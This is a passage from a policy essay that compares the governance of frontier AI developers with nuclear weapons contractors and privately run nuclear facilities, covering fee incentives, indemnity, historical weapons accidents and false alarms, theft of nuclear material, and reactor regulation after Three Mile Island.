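The government reimburses Triad's allowable costs and pays it a fee. Part of the fee is fixed at 1% of a cost estimate that the parties set when the contract began. The rest, up to about 1.3% of the same estimate, depends on performance. For the 2025 financial year, NNSA's *Modification No. P00194* (2024) lists a fixed fee of $22.3 million and a performance fee of up to $28.5 million. NNSA writes the performance criteria after trying to agree on them with Triad, and one NNSA official alone decides how much Triad has earned. Any unearned fee does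 not carry over to the next year.

The grades for 2025 appear in NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025):

| Goal | Performance fee available | Share earned |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons work | $10.0 million | 90% |
| Global nuclear security | $2.8 million | 93% |
| Science and technology | $2.8 million | 98% |
| Safety, security and business systems | $4.3 million | 85% |
| Construction and infrastructure | $4.3 million | 75% |
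| Leadership | $4.3 million | 93% |

Overall, Triad earned 89% of the performance fee, about $25 million. Including the fixed fee, it received roughly $47.5 million, a little over 1% of what the government committed to the contract that year.

NNSA praised Triad for delivering its first pit for the stockpile almost three months early. The agency also recorded electric shocks from poor control of live equipment and tears in the gloves workers use to handle plutonium. One facility completed only five of ten planned explosive tests, and several building projects ran late and over budget. Triad was slow to tell local officials about drone incursions and unplanned releases to the environment.

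Safety shares a goal with security, finance, legal work and computing, and that goal is worth 15% of the performance fee, so a bad year for safety would cost Triad little through the ordinary grades. A standard clause for such sites, *Conditional payment of fee, profit, and other incentives* (2024), sets heavier penalties for serious failures. The contracting officer can take between 26% and 100% of the year's fee, including the fixed part, if a failure kills or seriously injures a worker, or could reasonably have done so, or if top-secret weapons data is lost. The penalty is between 11% and 26% for lesser failures and up to 11% for minor ones. The officer must consider mitigating factors, such as whether the contractor reported the problem itself.

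NNSA's fee table shows that Triad earned 66% of its performance fee in its first year and between 87% and 91% in each of the next five. The government can judge a single project more harshly. NNSA's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2025 Award Fee Determination* (2026) gave the contractor at Savannah River, in South Carolina, 89% for its general work but only 39% on the subjective part of the fee for building a new plutonium plant.

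### Who pays for a nuclear accident

A contractor with a fee of $50 million could not pay for the damage from a major release of plutonium. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the Department of Energy indemnifies its contractors by promising to pay the public's claims against them after a nuclear accident. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2018) confirms that the federal government would ultimately bear these costs. Agencies normally may not promise money that Congress has not appropriated, but the act waives this rule for nuclear indemnities (Federal Register, 1997).

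Under the same act, owners of commercial reactors carry insurance and, unlike weapons contractors, pay into a shared pool after an accident. The insurance and the pool together cover up to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

Under the indemnity, victims' compensation does not depend on how much the contractor can pay. The indemnity also removes the contractor's strongest financial reason to be careful, so other pressures have to take its place. The department can fine contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules, cut their fees or replace them. Officials evidently think that few contractors would accept the work without protection. The Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) asks Congress to keep the coverage broad and mandatory and to extend it to more work abroad.

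### Replacing a contractor

After a short handover, the Los Alamos contract runs for five years, and NNSA alone decides whether to extend it for up to five more. When the contract ends, Triad must transfer its subcontracts, permits and other obligations to the successor NNSA names, while the buildings, plutonium and designs stay where they are.

Triad took over in November 2018 from Los Alamos National Security, a partnership of the University of California, the engineering firm Bechtel and two other companies. NNSA's *Los Alamos National Laboratory*, the official list of contract documents, includes a notice cutting the partnership's fixed fee for 2014 and taking back contract time it had already earned. ExchangeMonitor, a trade publication, reported that NNSA then cancelled the contract after a series of safety and management mishaps.

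The threat of replacement is weaker than it looks, because few organizations can run a weapons laboratory. The University of California ran Los Alamos alone for most of its history, was the main partner in the group that lost the contract, and belongs to Triad, the group that won it. NNSA has also given up some of its leverage over Triad. The contract provides for five one-year extensions, but Defense Daily's *LANL Prime Is Latest To Have Entire Option Package Picked Up* reports that the agency granted all five at once, keeping Triad in place until November 2028. However, ExchangeMonitor's *Most NNSA primes get high performance marks for fiscal 2025* reports that NNSA has invited bids to take over the Savannah River site in 2027.

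### What auditors have found

The Department of Energy carries out 90% of its mission through management and operating contracts like Triad's, so supervising contractors is much of its work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has kept this supervision on its list of high-risk government activities since 1990.

GAO's *DOE Contracting* (2026) examined the systems that contractors use to police themselves. It covered three companies that clean up contaminated sites rather than make weapons, but Triad has to run the same kind of system. Federal field offices at Hanford and in Idaho had judged their contractors' systems effective, although nobody had defined "effective" or set criteria for it. A review at Hanford found that the contractor had improperly closed and poorly documented nearly 40% of a sample of its most significant problems. In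 Idaho, the contractor reported 15 events in eight months that put workers at risk of too much radiation. At Los Alamos, training failures at the clean-up company in 2023 led to a stop-work order that delayed waste disposal by 90 days.

GAO also cites a 2024 study in which the department's own assessors examined a representative sample of about 4,000 problems across nine sites and found that contractors had mishandled a quarter of them. Four contractors had filed hundreds of nuclear safety breaches and shortcomings as optional suggestions, so they fixed them late or not at all. This is the most worrying finding in the report, because a government that relies on a contractor's own records to decide where to inspect will tend to look in the wrong places if those records are wrong.

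Auditors have also found problems with costs and delays. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) found that cost overruns on NNSA's major construction projects had grown from $2.1 billion to $4.8 billion since its 2023 assessment, and their combined delays from 9 years to 30. GAO attributed many of these problems to weak project management by the operating contractors or poor work by suppliers they oversaw. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* found that contractors generally underestimated the cost of fixed-price building work, and that NNSA did little to check how they made their estimates. In July 2026, as the Department of Energy was loosening its rules for managing projects, GAO warned that less oversight could reduce confidence in the results, according to ExchangeMonitor's *GAO urges DOE, NNSA to measure impact of project management overhaul* (2026).

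Some audits are more favourable. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *National Nuclear Security Administration’s Management and Operating Contractors Generally Classified Subcontracts* (2026) found that the operators of Los Alamos and of a plant in Kansas City mostly followed the rules on classifying subcontracts. Auditors look for faults, so their reports are a poor guide to how often contractors perform well. These reports describe a state that has kept the power to decide but often doesn't know how well its contractors carry out its decisions. None describes a contractor taking control of a weapon or selling one.

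### Rocky Flats

The worst known failure of this system happened at Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium pits for most of the Cold War. The federal government owned the plant, and the aerospace company Rockwell International ran it from 1975. On 6 June 1989, FBI and Environmental Protection Agency agents raided it to look for evidence of environmental crimes.

Rockwell lost the contract within months. In March 1992 it pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes, including violations of hazardous waste and water pollution laws. It paid a fine of $18.5 million, which was less than it had received in bonuses for running the plant.

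Rockwell maintained that the Department of Energy had known about its practices. The department was in a position to know, because it set the production targets, paid the bonuses and supervised safety. This also meant that the officials who might have slowed the work belonged to the organization that wanted the pits. The department had also argued, until a court ruled against it in 1984, that the main federal law on hazardous waste did not apply to its weapons plants. Members of the grand jury that investigated the case wanted to charge department officials as well as Rockwell employees, but prosecutors settled with the company and charged no individuals.

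The plant stopped making pits soon after the raid and never started again, so the work has moved to Los Alamos. Congress had already created an independent board in 1988 to review safety at weapons sites, although the board can only make recommendations.

Rocky Flats is evidence that state ownership alone does not make a dangerous activity safe. The contractor broke the law, and the agency that owned the plant and supervised the contractor failed to stop it. Other parts of the government were able to investigate and prosecute because they did not depend on the plant's output. A government that built its own frontier AI would face the same problem if one agency had to both deliver the models and judge whether they were safe.

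### How a frontier developer's position differs

Triad and a company such as Anthropic both employ experts to build something the government considers vital to national security, but they differ in almost every right that matters for control.

The government pays for everything at Los Alamos, and Triad cannot increase its fee through sales because the laboratory has no market. Investors and customers pay for frontier models, so developers gain from moving quickly and lose from falling behind, which gives them a reason to race that Triad does not have. A weapons contractor competes mainly when its contract comes up for bids, once every five or ten years.

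Ownership matters most when the government and a company have a serious dispute. The government owns the nuclear weapons sites and designs, so it can replace the contractors that run them. When DuPont left Hanford in 1946, General Electric took over and the reactors kept running. If Triad left Los Alamos, its successor would take over the site, the designs and most of the staff. An AI developer owns its model's weights, so the government cannot simply have another company take over the model. It has to switch to a competitor's model or try to force the developer to cooperate.

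Nuclear weapons contractors and frontier AI developers also have different buyers. Only the government may buy a warhead, though Los Alamos does some research for other agencies and outside partners, on the government's terms and for a fee of at most 1%. Frontier developers sell to almost anyone who accepts their rules, and they earn most of their income from civilian customers. When the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, each was worth at most $200 million, about a twentieth of what the government committed to Los Alamos that financial year.

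A nuclear weapons contractor has almost no right to refuse a use of what it builds. Its workers can stop a task because it is dangerous, but not because they object to the warhead's purpose. An organization that objects can decline to bid or leave when its contract ends, but the programme continues without it. A frontier AI developer can write limits into its terms of sale and train its models to refuse some requests, as Anthropic did before its dispute with the Pentagon. This power is a check on a government that wants to misuse AI, and the nuclear system has nothing like it, but it also lets an unelected company obstruct a lawful policy.

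AI developers differ most clearly from nuclear weapons contractors in having civilian income. NNSA can discipline Triad through the fee it pays because Triad exists to serve it. A government that provides only a small share of a developer's revenue lacks that leverage and has to rely on laws, permits or threats. To put AI developers in Triad's position, the government would have to replace their civilian income and decide what happens to the businesses and individuals who already use their models.

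AI developers also have no equivalent of the Price-Anderson indemnity, so the threat of lawsuits gives them a reason to be careful that weapons contractors largely lack. But a catastrophe could cost far more than a company's assets and insurance would cover. The public would bear the rest of the loss, as it would after a nuclear accident, but victims of an AI catastrophe would have no similar promise of compensation.

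The government's monopoly on nuclear weapons depends not only on contracts but also on the ban on private weapons, secrecy and the scarcity of the materials. Some proposals would have a government hire a contractor to run an AI laboratory, as the United States does at Los Alamos. Without similar barriers to private development, that government would own one of several frontier developers rather than hold a monopoly.

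## The safety record of nuclear weapons under state control

Only states have held nuclear weapons, and their safety record is mixed. Nobody has used one in war since August 1945, there is no known case of an accidental nuclear explosion, and only nine countries have the weapons today. But some of these states have accidentally dropped hydrogen bombs on their own territory, lost weapon designs to spies, and put their forces on alert against attacks that were not happening.

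### Accidents with the weapons

The Pentagon officially lists 32 serious accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. The Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981) reprints the list with comments. Most of the accidents involved aircraft. In several, the conventional explosive inside a bomb went off. Two of these accidents, at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968, scattered radioactive material over a wide area.

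The early accidents were less dangerous than they sound because crews usually carried the capsule of nuclear material separately from the bomb. In 12 of the first 13 accidents on the list, no weapon had its capsule in place. In the late 1950s the United States introduced bombs with the nuclear material sealed inside, which were quicker to use but lacked this protection. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion a "negligible factor", according to documents in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the weapons' arming and safety systems, were less confident. Their 1959 study described safety as a matter of probability, because a weapon kept ready for use could never be absolutely safe.

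On 24 January 1961, the right wing of a B-52 failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina. The bomber was on airborne alert, the practice of keeping some armed aircraft in the air at all times. Three of the eight crew members died, and two hydrogen bombs fell out as the aircraft broke up. Each had a yield of about four megatons, roughly 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

In *The final switch*, Wellerstein (2013) uses a Sandia film and a declassified review to reconstruct what happened to the first bomb. The bomb bay twisted and pulled out a pin that the crew would normally have removed from the cockpit. As the bomb fell away, a cable came loose and the bomb's generator started to supply power. Pressure switches responded to the altitude, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries came on. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch sent the signal to fire. The bomb did not explode,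 because nobody had turned the ready-safe switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit. In the film, Sandia's engineers say that switches of this type had operated by accident about 30 times elsewhere.

The second bomb's parachute did not open, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery. This left it further from exploding than the first bomb, but the impact turned its safety switch to "armed" and broke the contacts inside.

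Reese's *DoD nuclear mishaps*, a training text for a Pentagon agency, cites Goldsboro as a case where the safety devices worked. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said in 1963 that only "the slightest margin of chance" had prevented a nuclear explosion. McNamara's reading is better, because a series of barriers gives strong protection only if the barriers fail independently, and at Goldsboro the break-up of one aircraft defeated all but one.

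The government improved its weapons. Reese describes a later design that combines "strong links", switches that close only on a unique signal, with "weak links", vital parts that fail first in a fire or crash and disable the bomb. Airborne alert ended in 1968, partly because of Palomares and Thule. Officials also set a limit of one in a million on the yearly chance of an accidental nuclear explosion anywhere in the arsenal. In the mid-1970s, however, Sandia's reviewers could not determine how unsafe the existing weapons were, and they found four types that needed urgent attention. Senior officials replied that no weapon had yet gone off by accident, so further study and gradual replacement would be enough. The Pentagon accepted Sandia's recommendations in principle in 1979.

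The Soviet Union owned its weapons just as completely but handled them differently. Its bombers never flew patrols with nuclear weapons aboard (Podvig, 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*), so it avoided accidents like Goldsboro. Its submarines did patrol with nuclear weapons, and three of them sank, carrying a total of 25. In both countries, the pattern of accidents followed from decisions about readiness that any owner would have had to make.

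### False alarms

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, gave a false warning of a large Soviet missile attack. Software that simulated such an attack had entered the live warning display, and engineers could never reproduce the fault, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not on board.

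Two more alarms followed in June 1980, when a faulty 46-cent chip put twos in place of zeros in a routine message about the number of missiles launched. Bomber crews started their engines. During one false alarm in this period, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, heard by telephone that 2,200 missiles were on their way. He was a minute from calling the president when another call cancelled the warning. The National Security Archive dates the incident to November 1979, and Kimball (2019) to 3 June 1980.

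Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter that there might well be more false alerts, but that the people reading the data would prevent any irreversible step. They did so each time, but these months were calm compared with a real crisis, and they might have reacted differently to the same alert if Soviet missile tests had been under way. An adviser at the State Department wrote at the time that such alarms were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

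The most famous false alarm may have been less dangerous than its reputation suggests. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported missiles coming from the United States, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false. Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77* retells the usual version, in which Petrov trusted his instinct and averted a nuclear war. Podvig thinks a catastrophe was "extremely unlikely" whatever Petrov did. The alarm had probably reached the General Staff automatically. It could have led at most to a preliminary command, which connects the launch system without firing anything, and Soviet procedure was then to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Podvig has to rely mainly on memoirs and interviews, because almost no Soviet documents on accidents are available.

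### The flight from Minot

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded a B-52 with 12 cruise missiles that they believed had no warheads. Six of them carried nuclear warheads. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) traces the mistake to a change of plan. Staff had swapped one set of six missiles for another, but the daily work documents still listed the original set, whose warheads nobody had removed. The crew that opened the store failed to check the missiles properly. The towing crew, the crew chief and the aircrew should each have checked them again but did not.

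The next day the aircraft flew 1,400 miles to Barksdale in Louisiana, where a ground crew followed the procedure and found the warheads. For more than 36 hours, nobody had noticed that they were missing, according to the chairman's opening statement in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008).

Staff had been dropping precautions for years to save time. Placards and orange cones had once marked missiles without warheads, but by 2007 Minot used a single sheet of paper. Bomber crews no longer signed for each weapon by serial number, although land-based missile crews still did. The Defense Science Board noted that credible reports had warned for at least a decade of declining attention to nuclear work, with little lasting effect.

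The Air Force removed seven officers from their posts. It told the Senate that the weapons had never been unsafe and had always been in the hands of American airmen. The first claim is true in a narrow sense, but nobody was guarding the missiles as nuclear weapons, and a pilot in an emergency could have dropped them without knowing they were nuclear.

### Sagan's test of two theories

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used American nuclear weapons to test two theories about accidents in organizations. One of his questions was whether several layers of checking make an organization safe. High reliability theory holds that organizations can run hazardous technology with very few accidents. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the conditions for this, which include backup systems, authority for people close to the danger, constant training, a strong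 safety culture and learning from near misses. Normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow proposed in 1984, holds that in some systems the parts interact in ways that nobody foresaw, and faults spread faster than people can intervene. Perrow argued that such systems will have a serious accident sooner or later, however good the management.

Nuclear weapons seemed a hard test for Perrow's theory and the most likely place for high reliability theory to hold, because the armed forces had money, discipline and isolated bases, and no weapon had exploded by accident. Sagan searched formerly classified archives to find out how common near misses were, whether backups had helped, and whether the organizations had learned from their mistakes.

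Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* documents many close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. The alarm was wrongly wired at an airfield in Wisconsin, so pilots there ran to nuclear-armed fighters, believing war had begun, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. A bomber that crashed near Thule, Greenland, in 1968 had been circling an early-warning radar so that its crew could report if a Soviet attack destroyed it. If one of the bomber's own weapons had exploded near the radar, it would have looked like that attack, so the extra safeguard had created a new way to start a war by mistake.

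Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted normal accident theory better than the more optimistic high reliability theory. Officials tended to blame a chip or an operator and leave the system's design unchanged. Sagan did not claim that accidental war was close, and he accepted that safety measures had reduced the danger. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, also doubt that high reliability theory is much use for complex, high-risk systems.

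The test's weakness is that every close call ended safely, so an optimist can count each one as a success. Nobody knows how often a sequence of events like Goldsboro's would end in an explosion, and we would need to know that to decide between the theories.

A system's complexity and the speed at which faults spread through it do not depend on who owns it. If Sagan is right, moving frontier AI from companies to a government would not by itself make accidents less likely. It could make accidents harder to learn from, because governments can classify their mistakes. Podvig lists secrecy and the separation of departments among the factors that increased nuclear dangers. Companies also conceal faults, but a court or regulator can usually force them to hand over their records.

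### Theft and the spread of the bomb

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and communist, came to Los Alamos in 1944 with the British team and gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He worked for governments throughout and had passed British security checks. The first Soviet bomb closely copied the one dropped on Nagasaki and was tested on 29 August 1949, about four years earlier than American analysts had thought most likely. The Modern War Institute recounts that weather aircraft collected radioactive debris from the test on paper filters, but some senior officials in Washington still did not want to believe that the Soviets had tested a bomb. Air sampling could not detect a rival training a frontier model on stolen ideas.

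The next major theft of nuclear secrets was from a private contractor. In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in Amsterdam for a subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German consortium that enriches uranium for power stations. He copied designs for its centrifuges, the machines that separate out the kind of uranium a bomb needs, and took them home at the end of 1975. Pakistan built its bomb programme on them. Khan, by then the head of a government laboratory, went on to supply centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, until an intercepted shipment to Libya exposed the network in 2003. Pakistan's president pardoned him the following year, and how much the country's leaders knew about the transfers is still disputed. The affair began with lax security at a private company and became much worse when the head of a state laboratory spread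 the technology to other countries.

Fuchs and Khan both stole information, so their cases resemble the theft of model weights more than the hijacking of a warhead would. But even with Khan's drawings, Pakistan needed most of a decade to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, while someone who steals a finished model needs only enough chips to run it.

Despite these thefts, the bomb spread slowly. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have it by the 1970s. Nine have it today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. State control deserves some of the credit, since only governments could sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty or promise to defend allies that went without the bomb. The difficulty of making plutonium and enriched uranium probably mattered at least as much.

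### The arms race and the president's authority

State ownership removed the profit motive but did not prevent an arms race. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, and the Soviet Union later built tens of thousands of its own. Voters could hardly judge whether the buildup was excessive, because the US government did not publish the full figures until 2010. Secrecy also hid abuses. A presidential committee reported in 1995 that government-funded doctors had injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium in the 1940s, in nearly every case without their informed consent.

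Governments have been more successful at preventing unauthorized use. In 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for American weapons stationed in Europe, some of which allied forces would have fired in a war. The lock blocks the electrical signals that arm the weapon until someone enters the right code, and later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. A thief, an ally or a rogue officer with a locked bomb therefore cannot simply set it off. Developers can encrypt a model's weights in storage, but no such lock stops someone who obtains a decrypted copy from running it.

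Permissive action links constrain everyone except the person entitled to order a launch, who in the United States is the president alone. Other states have chosen differently. Podvig, for example, thinks it almost certain that the Soviet leader could not order a launch without the agreement of others. State ownership therefore does not require giving one person sole authority, as the United States has chosen to do.

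Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the president's sole authority to use nuclear weapons with the power of people such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic to release a model. In both cases one person can make a decision that might harm millions. She notes that members of Congress have proposed laws to limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, that most Americans are uncomfortable with sole authority, and that similar worries have arisen about the heads of AI companies. She considers it an important difference that a launch kills directly and within the hour, while a released model does harm later, through people who misuse it.

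The comparison is a useful warning about concentrated power, and it shows weaknesses in both systems. A US president is elected, but nobody has the legal power to veto a launch order in the few minutes available. An AI company's chief executive is unelected but answers to a board and the courts, and has time to hear objections. The company can also withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers. However, no president has ordered a nuclear attack since 1945, whereas the leading AI companies release new models every few weeks, so a small chance of error in each release would add up much faster.

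### How much eighty years without nuclear war can show

If nuclear war has the same probability *p* every year, and the years are independent, the chance of going 80 years without a nuclear war is (1 − *p*)^80.

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 80 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 2% |
| 1% | 45% | 18% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 53% |
| 10% | 0.02% | 88% |

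The record all but rules out a 10% yearly risk of nuclear war. It rules out anything above about 3.7% under the usual statistical convention, which rejects a value if it would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time. A yearly risk just below that level would still make a nuclear war more likely than not within 20 years. The record also does little to distinguish between lower values. Someone who initially thought 0.1% and 1% equally likely should now favour 0.1% by only about two to one.

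The true risk has also varied from year to year, and was surely higher in October 1962 than in 1995. No one could calmly study the record after a full-scale nuclear war, so the people who do study it will nearly always find that none has happened. Officials in the 1970s who were reassured by the absence of accidental explosions also inferred safety from a clean record, with even less evidence. Eighty years without an event cannot confirm that its yearly chance is below one in a million.

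Near misses could supply more evidence, but nobody has a full count. Maggelet and Oskins (2014), in *How Many Broken Arrows?*, show that the Pentagon's list of serious accidents grew from 17 in 1968 to 32 in 1980, and that it still leaves out four accidents during launches of Thor missiles in the Pacific in 1962. The list also omits a warhead's fall of about eight feet aboard an American warship in 1966, because officials classed it as an incident. The William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents* cites a 1970s study that found at least 1,200 American weapons had been involved in incidents of some kind between 1950 and 1968. Most were presumably minor, and a longer list would not show how close each came to disaster.

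Knowing the exact risk under state control would not settle the comparison with private control, because no company has ever owned a nuclear arsenal. Companies' record with frontier AI is far too short to make up for that. By the same 5% convention, the four years without a catastrophe since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 rule out only a yearly risk above 53%.

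## Dangerous technologies that private bodies run under licence

American companies have run nuclear reactors since the 1950s, and a few hold highly enriched uranium, which is used in nuclear bombs. Universities and drug companies keep the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague. Governments allow private bodies to hold these very dangerous things, but on conditions that regulators worked out slowly, often after something had gone wrong.

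### How companies came to own reactors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended the government's monopoly on reactors. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, attribute the change less to any shortage of electricity than to fear of losing prestige if the Soviet Union developed nuclear power first. The government still owned the fuel and leased it to companies. A 1964 act let companies own the fuel too.

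The Atomic Energy Commission, which already made the country's nuclear weapons, now had to both promote and regulate nuclear power. These duties soon conflicted. In 1956 a group of power companies applied to build a fast breeder reactor, an advanced and little-tested type, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The commission's panel of outside safety experts warned that nobody yet had enough information to show that the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While officials were still reviewing the application, the commission's chairman told Congress he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The commissioners approved construction by three votes to one and refused to give the governor of Michigan the experts' report. Ten years later some of the reactor's fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

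Congress reacted in 1957 by requiring the commission to publish the panel's advice and hold a public hearing on every reactor. The commission disliked these reforms but accepted them because they came in the same bill as the Price-Anderson indemnity, which the industry badly wanted. General Electric had threatened to stop work on a reactor in Illinois if there was no indemnity.

Between 1965 and 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission's licensing and inspection work grew by about 600%, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50%. Power companies were ordering reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts when experience was limited to units of about 200 megawatts or less. Engineers then tested emergency cooling on a small model, and about 90% of the water ran out through the simulated break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the test was not conclusive, but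 the commission tried to keep the result from the public and even from its oversight committee in Congress. In 1974 Congress separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion and made a new body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), responsible for safety.

### The missing uranium at Apollo

The Atomic Energy Commission trusted companies more with fuel than with reactors. In 1955 it decided that they needed no special rules for guarding or counting nuclear material. It reasoned that, as "prudent businessmen", they would take care of something so valuable, especially since they would have to pay for losses and the law punished theft severely. GAO (1967) examined the results of this policy at the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC), which processed uranium in Apollo, Pennsylvania.

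In 1965, while closing a large contract, NUMEC could not account for all the highly enriched uranium it had received. Government inspectors went back through the records to the plant's opening in 1957 and calculated that it had lost 178 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs. They traced 84 kilograms to known causes such as waste but could not explain the other 94 kilograms, which was enough for several bombs.

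Officials had known for years that the company's records were poor. A 1962 survey found that NUMEC could not tell which part of the plant was losing uranium, and the commission responded mainly with suggestions. The commission's New York office argued that inspectors should judge NUMEC by ordinary business standards, but GAO pointed out that there were none for this kind of material. Supervisors had also thrown away many production records while tidying up during a strike.

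GAO found no evidence of theft, but could not tell from the records when or where the uranium had gone. In *Sometimes Major Violations of Nuclear Security Get Ignored*, former NRC commissioner Gilinsky argues that Israel stole it. In *Nuclear material doled out 'like it was candy' 50 years ago*, Thomas (2017) reports that repeated investigations found no hard evidence of this, and that the uranium may be in the plant's old waste dump. Even if there was no theft, it is a serious failure that nobody can settle the matter after sixty years.

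NUMEC settled a bill of about $1.1 million for its uranium losses, partly by returning material. But the bill reflected the uranium's value to the government as a product, which was a tiny fraction of the harm that a bomb made from stolen uranium could do. A company that considered only its own bill would spend far too little on security. Frontier developers are in a similar position, because the theft of a model's weights could harm the public much more than it harms the owner.

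The rules changed slowly. In October 1964 the commission loosened them, dropping its security requirements for unclassified material when a contractor was liable for losses, according to *A Safeguards Case Study of the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation* (Altman, Hockert and Quinn, 1980). From 1967 it required certain licensees to keep written accounting procedures and count their material at least once a year. A few years later, GAO found a plant with broken gate locks and holes in its fence big enough for a person to get through. General rules on guarding nuclear material followed in 1973, and the NRC proposed stricter ones in 1979.

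The government never fully took the material back from private companies. *GAO Report*, by the watchdog group POGO, describes two private plants, in Tennessee and Virginia, that make fuel for the navy's reactors. Together they were licensed to store 50 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, enough for thousands of weapons. POGO complained that the plants were held to a lower security standard than government weapons sites with the same material, because they had to prepare for only about half as many attackers.

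### What a reactor licence requires

Under the 1954 act, a company needs a permit to build a reactor and a licence to load fuel and run it. For the construction permit, it submits a safety analysis covering the site, the design and the plan of operation, which the regulator's staff and the expert panel review separately. In the early years the commission would let building start while some safety questions remained open, provided the company resolved them before operation. This helped a new technology develop, but companies had often spent heavily by the time the regulator made its final decision. Since 1989 companies have also been able to apply for both at once.

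An operating reactor remains under inspection. GAO suggested in 1967 that the government should have stationed an inspector at Apollo, and in 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission began trying this at reactors. Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* records that there were 20 resident inspectors in 1978 and that every operating site had them by 1981. Each plant now has at least two, according to the NRC. These inspectors visit the control room every morning, read the operators' logbooks and attend the daily planning meeting. They can walk around without an escort and get documents themselves.

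Congress worried that nuclear plant inspectors who saw the same people every day would lose their objectivity, and that no single inspector could know enough about every part of a reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission forbids inspectors to socialize with plant employees and sends in specialists for technical work. The inspectors are there by law, whereas the outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI are there by agreement with the companies.

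The operator must report an incident to the NRC, within an hour if it has declared an emergency, and later explain in writing what happened. The NRC can order the operator to shut down a reactor and keep it shut. In 1987 it shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because control-room staff had been sleeping on duty.

### Three Mile Island and inspection by rivals

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water drained from the reactor. The operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling to a trickle, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine in the reactor, fewer than 20 escaped. Two decades of health studies found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident. Walker and Wellock add that similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants,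 but nobody had put the information together and passed it on.

The NRC responded with tougher training and testing for operators, better emergency planning, more resident inspectors and a new office to study incidents at all plants. Within months, the power companies had also set up their own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced staff to evaluate plants, trains operators, analyses incidents and helps struggling plants. Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety*, written when INPO was launched, gives the institute's first budget as $11 million a year and describes a plan to require plants to follow its recommendations to be eligible for insurance.

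Devanney, a critic of the NRC, explains that companies submitted to this because the Price-Anderson Act's shared pool for accident claims meant that each company in effect insured all the others. He adds that it would be nearly impossible to insure a plant outside INPO. A badly run plant also threatened public support for its competitors, as Three Mile Island had just shown.

Performance at American reactors did improve, from about 56% of maximum output in 1980 to 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. Output measures reliability more than safety, since a plant that keeps breaking down produces less. Automatic emergency shutdowns, a closer indicator of safety, fell from several a year at a typical reactor in the early 1980s to fewer than one by the late 1990s.

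It is much harder to say how much of this INPO caused. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* credits industry leadership and self-regulation, while *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* credits the NRC's reforms. Both began at about the same time and covered the same plants, so no group of reactors had one without the other. Most of the gain in output also came in the 1990s, when larger companies were buying up plants and competition in electricity was growing. And the industry had almost stopped building plants. Wallace (2011), in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, counts 100 cancelled plants and 32 years without a new licence after the accident, so operators spent decades getting better at running reactors they already had, whereas frontier AI developers replace their systems every few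 months.

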